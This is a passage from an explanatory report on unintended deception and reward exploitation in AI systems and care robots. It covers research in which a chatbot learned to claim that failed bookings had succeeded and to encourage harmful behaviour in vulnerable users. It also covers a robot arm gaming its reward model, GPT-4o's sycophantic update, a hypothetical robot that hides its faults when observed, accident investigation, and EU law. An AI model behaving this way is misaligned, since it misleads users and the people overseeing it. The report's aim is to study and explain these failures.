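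They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever a policy that isn't truly the best is rated above one that is, provided that the same situation always looks the same to the rater. This follows because G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻. The higher-rated policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best one, so on average it must have larger overestimates, smaller underestimates, or both.

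A designer can try to build the rater's limited view into the reward model. In four small simulated cases, training with this adjustment found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary training found it in none. But the designer has to know what the rater believes on seeing an empty log, and that differs between people. Lang and colleagues also show that some situations remain ambiguous even with this knowledge and unlimited ratings.

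### When another model does the rating

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so robot developers increasingly use reward models that score camera images against a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot arm trains on such scores. The arm had to open the middle drawer, and a reward model called Robometer scored eight frames from each attempt.

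At the start, the simulated arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer, the wrong one, further open. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the arm trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

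Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials in each condition.

| Training | Right drawer (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer's scores, corrected | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer did not need to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. Training of this kind approximately multiplies the share of each outcome by a factor that grows with its score:

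new share ∝ old share × exp(score / λ)

The smaller λ is, the further training moves the policy. Suppose successes make up 17% of attempts and score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures make up 14% and score 0.7, and the remaining 69% achieve little and score 0.1 (the scores are invented). After training with λ = 0.5, the shares become 37%, 25% and 37%. Although successes score highest, wrong-drawer failures also become more common, because both replace attempts that achieve almost nothing.

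This is hard to notice with the usual checks. A developer who watched only the success rate would see it rise. The reward model also looked accurate, since it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

The explanation also predicts when the problem will occur. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues compared three arrangements and predicted before training that the fault would grow in only one. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

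Their correction scores each attempt again on images in which every object not mentioned in the instruction is back in its original place. An arm that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. These images are easy to produce in a simulator, where these policies were trained, but a robot that learns from real camera images would need another way to produce them.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how vision-language reward models can give contradictory scores to the same robot movement when someone rephrases the task. A robot could then receive a reward or a penalty for reasons unrelated to what it did.

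### Users who are easy to win over

Many companies would like to train on feedback from their own customers because it is free and reflects what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this kind of training could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, had it talk to more simulated users, and trained it again.

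In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. As in Lang and colleagues' example of the empty log, the system hid an error from the person rating it.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have booked tickets and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather. This is harder for customers to detect, because they will notice a missing ticket at the airport but may never learn that a software error led to their doubts about the weather.

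In another setting, users described problems such as drug use. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else properly. This was also an unintended bias, since the chatbot treated vulnerable people systematically worse.

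Ordinary tests are poor at finding such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. The retrained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. This is arguably worse than doing nothing, because better scores make the remaining harm harder to notice.

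The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose the 2% figure, so the results don't show how many real users would reward bad advice. The simulated users' self-descriptions made the gullible ones easy to pick out, although the effect persisted when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

Home robots may be more exposed to this problem than systems trained by paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share. A care robot that learns from one man's reactions has months to learn what he rewards. It may well learn to agree that he can skip his exercises if that pleases him.

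### The flattering update of April 2025

A milder case occurred in a real product when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

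OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may like flattering advice when they receive it but regret it a month later, when nobody asks them for a rating.

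The tests before the launch mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It followed the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. The ratings were weak evidence of whether the model was sycophantic, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in a trial just as they do in training.

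All of this is OpenAI's own account. As with the reports that Cruise commissioned, its admissions, such as the testers' early concerns, are more credible than its excuses. Very many people could have been exposed, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

### Is it deception if nobody meant it?

The answer depends partly on whether deception is defined by its effect or by intention, and partly on the case. The simulated hand gave raters a false belief and kept its position because they held that belief. If it had simply missed the object, the raters would have seen the miss and training would have corrected it. That is a good reason to use a stronger word than "error". Lang and colleagues use a definition of this type, under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Danaher's definition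 would probably include the hand too, with approval as the ulterior end.

The drawer-opening robot is a weaker example of deception. It raised its score from a reward model, which has no beliefs and so cannot be deceived, and anyone in the room could see which drawer was open. A developer who read only the rising scores might be misled, but the robot did not need to mislead anyone to raise its score, so "exploiting a faulty reward" describes its behavior better than "deception" does.

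It is unclear whether the system itself intends to deceive. Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while showing a willingness to manipulate them, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of intent, because the reasoning that a language model writes down doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its answer. Training may have changed the justifications along with the behaviour.

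"Emergent deception" is therefore a reasonable name for what the hand and the booking chatbot did, if it describes the behaviour and leaves open who is to blame. But the term may make the machine seem at fault and distract from the people who chose what to reward.

Those people's position changes once they find out. Suppose the care robot's training has favoured false reports of "tablet taken", and the man's daughter sends the maker a photograph of a full box of tablets. If the maker keeps the reports because reassured families renew their subscriptions, the daughter is no better off than if someone had scripted the message. This is deceptive design, because although the maker did not invent the feature, it is now choosing to keep it for the false belief it produces.

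If the maker keeps the reports only because a repair would delay the next release, the label fits less well. The maker would prefer the reports to be true, and is acting like one that ships a detector with a known weakness. But it is still deceiving the daughter if it goes on advertising the reports as reliable. By its own account, OpenAI did neither of these things with the April update, because it withdrew the model within days of recognising the problem. If it had kept the update because flattered users came back more often, the flattery would have been deceptive design from then on.

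A maker can also avoid finding out whether its robot's reports are true. It could test ten versions of the software, release the one families rate highest and never compare the reports with the tablets left in the box. Like the robot's training, this process selects for what people approve of, whether or not it is true. Someone at the company would have decided not to count the tablets, though nobody would have decided to deceive the families.

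## How investigators tell the three sources apart

Counting the tablets left in the man's flat shows how many doses he missed, but not whether sabotage, a poor detector or a misread wave caused the care robot's failure. Investigators can tell these causes apart because each would leave different evidence.

If someone programmed the robot to neglect the man, the failures should depend on whatever the rule specifies, such as his room number, and not on how he looks. They should start on the day someone installed the rule or sent the command. If he moved out, the robot might well neglect the next tenant too.

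If the detector is at fault, investigators would expect the robot to set off and film an occupied room without detecting anyone. They would expect this from the first day, and more often when the occupant is in a wheelchair or under a blanket. They would also expect robots with the same software to miss similar people in other homes.

If the robot misread his gestures, it should have visited reliably at first, then less and less often after recorded waves. A new robot with the same software should still visit him.

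Investigators can use a month of records to narrow the choice. Suppose the robot delivered the tablet on 9 of 30 mornings, entered the room but registered nobody on another 9, and stayed on its charger on the remaining 12 (all figures for the flat are invented). The nine visits when it registered nobody suggest a problem with the detector. Either a hidden rule or a learned habit could explain the 12 mornings on the charger, so investigators need further tests to tell which.

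### Changing one trait

To test for bias, investigators change one trait of the person and keep everything else the same. They switch off the robot's learning so that it doesn't pick up new habits during the test, and seat a volunteer where the man usually sits. They then replace the armchair with a wheelchair, keeping the room, light and clothes the same. Azeem and colleagues did the same with text by changing only the description of the person in the prompt.

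Suppose the robot finds the volunteers in 19 of 20 runs with the armchair and 11 of 20 with the wheelchair. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. The runs won't be independent if the same volunteer sits in the same pose every time, so the test needs several people. A wheelchair also lowers the head and adds metal and wheels to the image. Further runs with a low stool would help show which of these changes matters.

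This test can reveal a difference in treatment, but not whether anyone intended it. The difference would be the same if a programmer had told the robot to ignore wheelchairs. The test also does little to explain the 12 mornings when the robot stayed on its charger and never started looking for him.

### Replaying the records with learning frozen

For those mornings, investigators need copies of the robot's policy saved at earlier dates. They feed each copy the same sensor records, with learning switched off, and note what it would have done. Suppose the copy from delivery day would have set off on all 30 recorded mornings, and the copies from days 10, 20 and 30 on 24, 15 and 7 of them. The input was identical, so the change must lie in the policy, and a gradual decline suggests a learned habit. A rule installed on day 12 would more likely have produced counts of 30, 30, 0 and 0.

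Investigators can also rerun the learning with the waves deleted from the records. If the robot then keeps setting off every morning, the waves were necessary for it to learn to stay away. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) recommend this kind of reasoning in *Robot Accident Investigation*. They use why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of causes and effects and check each link by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. In the flat, the graph might trace the mornings on the charger back to the waves, then to the late visits, and then to the detector.

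The records fit the replay only as long as the copy does what the real robot did. If the copy turns left where the robot turned right, the next recorded camera image shows the wrong part of the room. Replay is therefore better at testing the first decision of the morning than a whole visit. Rerunning the learning has a similar weakness, because a robot that had kept visiting would have met situations that the records don't contain. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds that a replay's results can depend on the model version, the settings and the random seed. Investigators should repeat the replay and report how much the results vary.

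### Looking for intent

Evidence of intent comes mostly from people's documents. The software's change history shows which account altered the visiting schedule and when. Training instructions show what the designers asked for, and test reports show whether anyone knew that the detector missed wheelchair users. Internal messages may reveal what people wanted, so they mattered in the inquiry into Cruise's account of its collision.

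Incentives are weaker evidence of deception, because every maker that sells subscriptions gains when families feel reassured, whether or not it is honest. A bonus tied to the number of "tablet taken" messages would be more suspicious, but it could as easily result from careless management as from a plan to deceive.

Even an explicit rule may have an innocent explanation. An engineer may have told the robot to skip the man's room while he was in hospital and then forgotten to delete the instruction. Signs of concealment are stronger evidence of deliberate deception. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for code that suspends the rule whenever a maintenance engineer logs in.

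The table shows how far different results would take an inquiry.

| Invented result | What it supports | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds people in 19 of 20 runs with an armchair and 11 of 20 with a wheelchair | The detector is biased against wheelchair users | That nobody intended the bias, or that it caused every missed dose |
| Policy copies set off on 30, 24, 15 and 7 of the same 30 mornings | The robot learned to stay away | That it learned from honest gestures |
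| Policy copies set off on 30, 30, 0 and 0 mornings, with an update on day 12 | The update changed the behaviour | Malice, since a bug could do the same |
| An engineer's account added a rule to skip the room | Someone chose to stop the visits | Who used the account, or why |
| No gap, no change over time and no rule | No fault under the tested conditions | That the robot is safe under other conditions |

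### A flight recorder for robots

Telling the three sources apart depends on records that many robots may not keep. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state.

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a first draft of a standard. It specifies time-stamped records of what the sensors measured, the commands the control software sent to the motors, where the joints actually moved, the commands people gave and what the robot decided. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The suggested default is to store movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera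 image every ten, and to log commands as they occur. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

That design suits investigating a sudden accident better than a habit learned over weeks. The draft's example camera image is 307,200 bytes, so saving one every ten seconds would take about 2.7 gigabytes a day and fill a 32-gigabyte card in 12 days. By the time anyone investigated the missing tablets, the robot would have overwritten the records from the weeks in which it learned to stay away. The movement records are also far too infrequent to reconstruct how a gripper struck someone's wrist, because a gripper moving at one metre per second travels two metres between records.

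The draft also makes nearly all the operational data optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. This allows for robots with different sensors, but a recorder could comply without storing anything that explains a choice. Makers can add their own fields, but the draft includes none for the version of the learned policy, which the replay test needs. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends much fuller logs, with ideally lossless sensor recordings and a history of the robot's behaviour, parameters and control variables.

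More detailed logs would also record more of the man's private life. *Embodied AI* (2025) calls for future standards to require black boxes, but warns that the devices would give data thieves another target.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and to Article 19, which covers keeping the logs. These duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for products that other safety laws already cover.

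Under the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that these requirements must instead be added to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. That regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, as Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) notes. A care robot sold as machinery could therefore be in people's homes for a year and a half before the AI Act's logging requirements apply to it.

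### Interviews and staged accidents

Investigators also conduct interviews, because a recorder doesn't capture what people did out of its view. *Robot Accident Investigation* works through a fictional case in which Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators interview Rose, the cleaner, a paramedic, the manager of the housing complex and the neighbour who found her, and get a report from her doctor. The robot's log shows faulty sensor readings and a lost connection to the home's central hub. The cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant, which almost certainly damaged the sensors.

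Rose's robot suffered from neither malice, bias nor a misread gesture. An inquiry that considered only those three explanations would have missed the disinfectant.

Winfield and colleagues would have an independent investigator lead a team of independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the robot's maker. The engineer can interpret the data but may have a reason to protect the company.

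Investigators also keep accident investigation separate from blame, as aviation does, because people speak more openly if their answers can't be used to punish them. The drawback is that such an inquiry isn't designed to establish intent. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a successor to the ethical black box for systems with several AI agents. It is meant to supply one certified record for both a blame-free analysis and a finding of who contributed how much. A shared record seems workable for sensor data, but a frank interview is harder to share.

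The researchers then tested the approach with volunteers. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield describes an April 2022 pilot based on Rose's accident. It used a Pepper robot, and five colleagues played the resident (now called Ross), neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. Only the person playing Ross knew the full story. Two investigators inspected the scene and the log, questioned everyone and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS, the project behind these trials, reports that other investigators also succeeded in the full version that July. In June 2023, investigators used the log and testimony to trace a toy dog's changed behaviour to a software virus.

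The most detailed account is *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). It describes two incidents staged in a mock warehouse with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. A worker called Paul, wearing the frame, scuffled with his colleague Mike, who fell and accused Paul of pushing him on purpose. Later, a box fell on Paul's face. The recorder stored 12 values per second, and all of them dropped to zero at the moment of Paul's accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power, which the organisers had arranged.

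Investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms during the scuffle, but a fault had kept it from recording the signals from Paul's muscles. The recorder therefore helped them investigate the mechanical failure but not the possible deliberate act. Complete muscle data might have settled whether Paul pushed Mike, but it would not have shown whether he meant to hurt him.

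Even the finding of a power loss was less certain than it looked. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of this, but they later recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators warned that logs can be persuasive but misleading because they record only part of what happened.

These trials show that outsiders to a scenario can reconstruct it from a log and interviews. But the trials were not independent, because the project that designed the recorder also staged the accidents, and the exoskeleton's lead investigator had co-written the method. The accounts describe a robot with preset behaviour, a virus and a cut power supply, but no biased detector or misread gesture, so nobody has shown that the recorder can tell those two apart.

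### Where the tests fail

Some faults appear only under rare conditions. If a robot neglects the man in one situation out of a thousand, investigators who run 100 randomly chosen tests have a 90% chance of missing it, and they would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A malicious programmer can make detection harder still by having the robot behave well whenever a second person is in the flat. No test with an investigator present would then trigger the fault. Reading the code might reveal such a condition, but not if someone trained it into a neural network's parameters.

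The recorder's log is also harder to interpret when a robot uses a learned model. For a neural network, a log of internal ethical reasoning would contain thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that this kind of log would show exactly why a robot had decided wrongly, which may hold for a robot that follows written rules. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe techniques for tracing behaviour back to training examples or comparing a model's parameters with those of a clean copy, but regard the results as indications, not proof.

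Updates can destroy evidence during an inquiry. If the maker installs new software overnight, investigators may test a different model from the one running when the neglect occurred. They should first disconnect the robot from the network, stop it learning and copy its memory, logs and policy, starting with the data that would be lost soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want makers to provide a verifiable, time-stamped link between each observed behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it, but no mechanism for this is standard yet.

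Access to evidence is also uneven. The man's daughter can watch the robot and try a different chair. The care home may hold logs, but only the maker, which is also a suspect, is likely to have the training data, the old policies and the messages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the people an incident affects first are often the least able to get the evidence that best explains it.

A wrongdoer can make deliberate harm look like a mistake. The engineer with a grudge could delete the pictures of wheelchair users from the training set instead of writing a rule about one room. The robot would then look like an ordinary case of unintended bias in both the one-trait test and the replay. Investigators could detect his intent only if they found a record of the deletion or a message about it.

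Investigators have to know how errors arise before they treat a run of errors that all benefit the maker as a sign of fraud. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that eight false reports would all be "tablet taken" would be 1 in 256. But a sensor that registers an empty saucer as a swallowed pill can err only in that direction, so it would produce the same pattern without any fraud.

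### Mixed causes and the repairs they need

Hostile people can exploit a robot's normal learning to harm its owner, as users did with the chatbot Tay. For example, a nephew who stands to inherit could wave the robot away every morning until it stopped coming. The replay would show the same gradual decline as before, and only the camera images or an interview would reveal who had waved the robot away.

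A company can leave an unintended bias in place after learning of it. The robot behaves the same before and after the company finds out, so investigators need the date of the test report that revealed the bias and a record of what managers did next. They should report the origin of the bias and the decision to leave it in place as separate findings.

Retraining the detector on balanced pictures would leave a hostile insider's rule in place. It would help to remove the rule, check what else he changed and require a second person to approve changes. Those measures would not prevent a misread gesture, because the man is entitled to wave at his own robot. The robot needs a better way to interpret the wave, or a rule that it must keep offering the medicine whatever it has learned. The nephew's case calls for a limit on whose gestures the robot learns from.

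In the flat, the evidence points to both the detector and the learned habit, so repairing only one would leave the man without many of his tablets. With a perfect detector and the policy from day 30, the robot would still set off on only 7 of 30 mornings. With the original policy and the old detector, it would set off every morning but find him on about 15 of the 30, and its late visits would soon prompt more waves. After making both repairs, the maker should repeat the wheelchair test and the replay, and compare the robot's reports with the tablets in the box. A person should bring the medicine until these checks are complete.

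## Who is responsible, and when intent matters in law

Suppose investigators conclude that the care robot stayed on its charger because it had misread the man's waves. Nobody told it to neglect him, and an engineer checking the software finds no faulty line. The man still missed his heart tablets, and his daughter wants to know who is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Possibly nobody is responsible when a robot causes harm, according to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between actions. With an ordinary machine, who has control depends on the instructions. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes,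 the manufacturer is responsible, because no instructions prepare a user for that.

A machine that keeps learning can depart from its instructions. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that varies its walk to save battery power. It finds that galloping uses less energy, and one day it runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents could hardly have expected it when they switched the robot on. More careful engineering would not have ruled it out, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them, and that holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust. He also thinks that society can't escape the problem by giving up learning machines, because it can't do without them.

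Matthias's argument doesn't apply equally well to all three sources of harm. An engineer who secretly programs the robot to skip one man's door controls the behaviour that causes the harm, so there is no responsibility gap. The gap is also small for the biased detector. Matthias is right that nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, but a detector that stopped learning before delivery behaves the same way in the maker's test room as in the flat, so the maker could have tested it with someone in a wheelchair. The misread waves are the hard case, because the robot learned from them after delivery.

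Even in that case, the maker could have known that some residents would wave, though not that this man would. Suppose one robot in a hundred learns to avoid its owner, and the maker sells 10,000 of them (invented figures). It should then expect about 100 neglected residents, and the chance that there will be none is practically zero. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind and rejects it, because a figure for how most elevators perform doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't fail. That is a fair answer to the question of who controlled one robot on one morning, but the maker had full control over the decision to sell 10,000 of them. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

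### Assumptions, supervision and profit

In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) trace the problem to the assumptions behind robot learning. A robot can't learn from experience without background hypotheses, for example about the environment it will work in. These hypotheses are conjectures, which limits how well anyone can predict or control what the robot will do around people. Santoro and his co-authors analyse responsibility for damage in light of those limits and call for research into how to anticipate and cope with harmful errors.

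In the care robot's case, this approach lets investigators examine two specific assumptions built into its software: that people wave away things they don't want, and that a person who doesn't want a visit this week won't want one next month. The designers could have written both assumptions down and asked what would happen if they were false. They could then have added a rule that the robot must offer the medicine every morning, whatever it has learned. A maker that never asked that question is easier to blame than one that tested its assumptions on a range of residents and was unlucky with this one.

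Marino and Tamburrini have also argued that engineers can't escape all responsibility just because they lack complete control over what their robots do. They compare engineers to parents, who may have to answer for damage done by a child they failed to supervise, even when no clear chain of causes connects them to it. The comparison is inexact because a parent is usually nearby, whereas a maker may not find out for months what a robot is doing in someone's bedroom, and closer supervision would mean sending more data about that person's private life to a server. But parents don't design their children's learning process or sell it to strangers, so in those respects a maker has less of an excuse.

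The law can also make whoever profits from the robots pay for the harm, regardless of who is to blame. If each of the 100 expected cases costs €20,000 in medical care and compensation, the total is €2 million, or €200 for each robot sold. The maker can add that to the price or take out insurance. It also has a financial reason to prevent the harm, since a safeguard that halved the number of cases would save it €100 per robot.

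This answers the question of who pays, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. For most of his article, however, he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. That makes the gap look wider than it is, because a company can owe compensation without being guilty of anything. But the man's daughter may also want somebody to explain what happened and admit that the robot should never have been able to learn to stay away, which an insurance payment doesn't give her.

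### Do people blame a machine less?

People who hear about a wrong usually ask why someone did it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) suspected that people would be less angry when a machine did it, because a machine seems to have no motive, and tested this in eight studies for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In several of the studies, participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women because its initial screening of applications systematically rates women lower. Some participants read that an algorithm did the rating, and others that a human-resources specialist did. Participants then rated their reactions on scales from 0 to 100.

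| What participants rated | Number of participants | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far prejudice motivated the ratings | 770 | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company | 458 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The first two rows come from the same study, in which outrage was about 12 points (0.42 standard deviations) lower for the algorithm than for the specialist. When Bigman and colleagues adjusted for how prejudiced participants thought the algorithm or the specialist was, the difference shrank to less than one point and was no longer significant. So participants seem to have been less angry with the algorithm mainly because they thought it less prejudiced, though they still rated its prejudiced motive at 59 out of 100.

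The first 240 people in this study had not shown a significant difference (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after a result narrowly misses significance makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, and the result remains significant after correction for repeated testing. Five further experiments, on discrimination by race, age or gender, found a difference in the same direction. The largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, showed the smallest effect, 0.26 standard deviations. That estimate probably reflects the general public better than the 0.80 from a sample of 122.

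A sample of 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms was also less outraged by a biased program (an average of 6.16 out of 7) than by a biased man (6.60). The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI.

It is less clear that companies benefit. In the study behind the table's third row, participants were more annoyed with a company that used an algorithm even before they heard of any discrimination (23.6 against 11.4). The news then raised their outrage by about 41 points if an algorithm was to blame and by 49 points if a person was, so the final difference between the two companies was small and not significant. In another study, participants compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the biased algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54.4 against 59.7. They also gave less praise when an algorithm, rather than a person, had favoured women. A company that lets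 a machine make its decisions may therefore get less credit for good results as well as less blame for bad ones.

To test whether attributed motive causes the outrage, Bigman and colleagues gave some of their 783 participants details about the people who wrote the biased program. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, nearly the same as for a biased man (5.85). It fell to 4.96 when the company was founded and run by women and paid both sexes equally, although the program rejected women for the same jobs in both versions. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company, so in a study of 737 participants they also described the algorithm in more human terms. This made participants attribute more prejudice to it but didn't make them angrier. Attributed motive evidently affects outrage,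 but it can't fully explain it.

It is also unsettled whether people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who judged an algorithm to be more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. The poster shares an author with the earlier work, so simple rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the contradiction. Publicity about biased algorithms may have changed what people expect, or the wording of the stories may matter a good deal.

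The liability result in the table's last row is the most relevant to courts, but it is narrower than it may seem. The 225 participants were all men. They read that the rejected women were suing for *intentional* discrimination and that such a claim requires proof of intent. Participants who gave the company a lower liability rating because they thought an algorithm has no intentions may have been applying the rule correctly rather than excusing the company. The study doesn't show how people would judge a claim that doesn't depend on intent.

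### The EU ban on manipulation and deception

In the European Union, a company can break the law on deceptive AI without meaning to deceive anyone. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive systems, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* appeared two days later. They aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the ban. All four of these conditions have to hold:

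1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must make people appreciably less able to take an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
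4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the care robot's maker has scripted its "tablet taken" reports, and because of them the daughter decides not to visit her father, who goes without his medicine. The ban can apply even though the father was not the person deceived, because the fourth condition also covers harm to another person.

Because of the word "effect", the third condition can be met even if the maker didn't aim to distort anyone's behaviour. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that intention is not required. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that some of the bans can apply whatever the company intended or knew.

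The second condition seems harder to meet, because "purposefully" suggests that someone must have had a purpose. But the European Commission applies the word only to manipulative techniques, not to deceptive ones. It says that even a manipulative technique can qualify if it "objectively" aims to control people's behaviour, whether or not the company or the system intends harm.

The guidelines then deal directly with techniques that a system has learned by itself. In the Commission's view, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may pick up manipulation from training data that contains many examples of it, or because manipulating the people who rate it earns higher ratings. It may likewise learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. This describes quite closely the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object,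 and the chatbot that told customers it had booked their tickets. (Neither would break the ban as a research experiment, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, so a trial in an occupied care home would need to comply.)

As an exception, the Commission does not count a system's manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Companies are also expected to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour, where these are feasible and proportionate. A case about learned manipulation would therefore probably depend on how careful the company had been. If a maker trained its robot on ratings from families and never compared the robot's reports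 with the tablets left in the box, it would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate steps.

A sensor that mistakes an empty saucer for a swallowed pill is harder to classify. It produces the same false report, and the Commission's definition of deceptive techniques includes presenting false information with the effect of deceiving people. But a broken sensor is hardly a "technique" in the ordinary sense, and under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. A regulator would probably treat it as an ordinary safety defect, at least until the maker learned of the fault and left it in place.

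The maker can't rely on disclosing that the robot is a machine either. The Commission accepts that visibly labelling chatbots and deepfakes lowers the risk of deception. But the daughter already knows that a machine sends the reports, and a label wouldn't tell her that they are false.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The daughter can therefore complain without first proving her case, and the authority has greater powers to investigate than she does.

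### Rules on bias, learning and compensation

The ban on manipulation does little for people whom a robot fails to detect. A detector that misses wheelchair users leaves them without help but doesn't influence their decisions. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only when a system *exploits* the vulnerability. A robot that overlooks a disabled man is not exploiting his disability. A companion robot that learned to pressure confused old people into longer conversations would fit the article much better, if significant harm was likely to follow.

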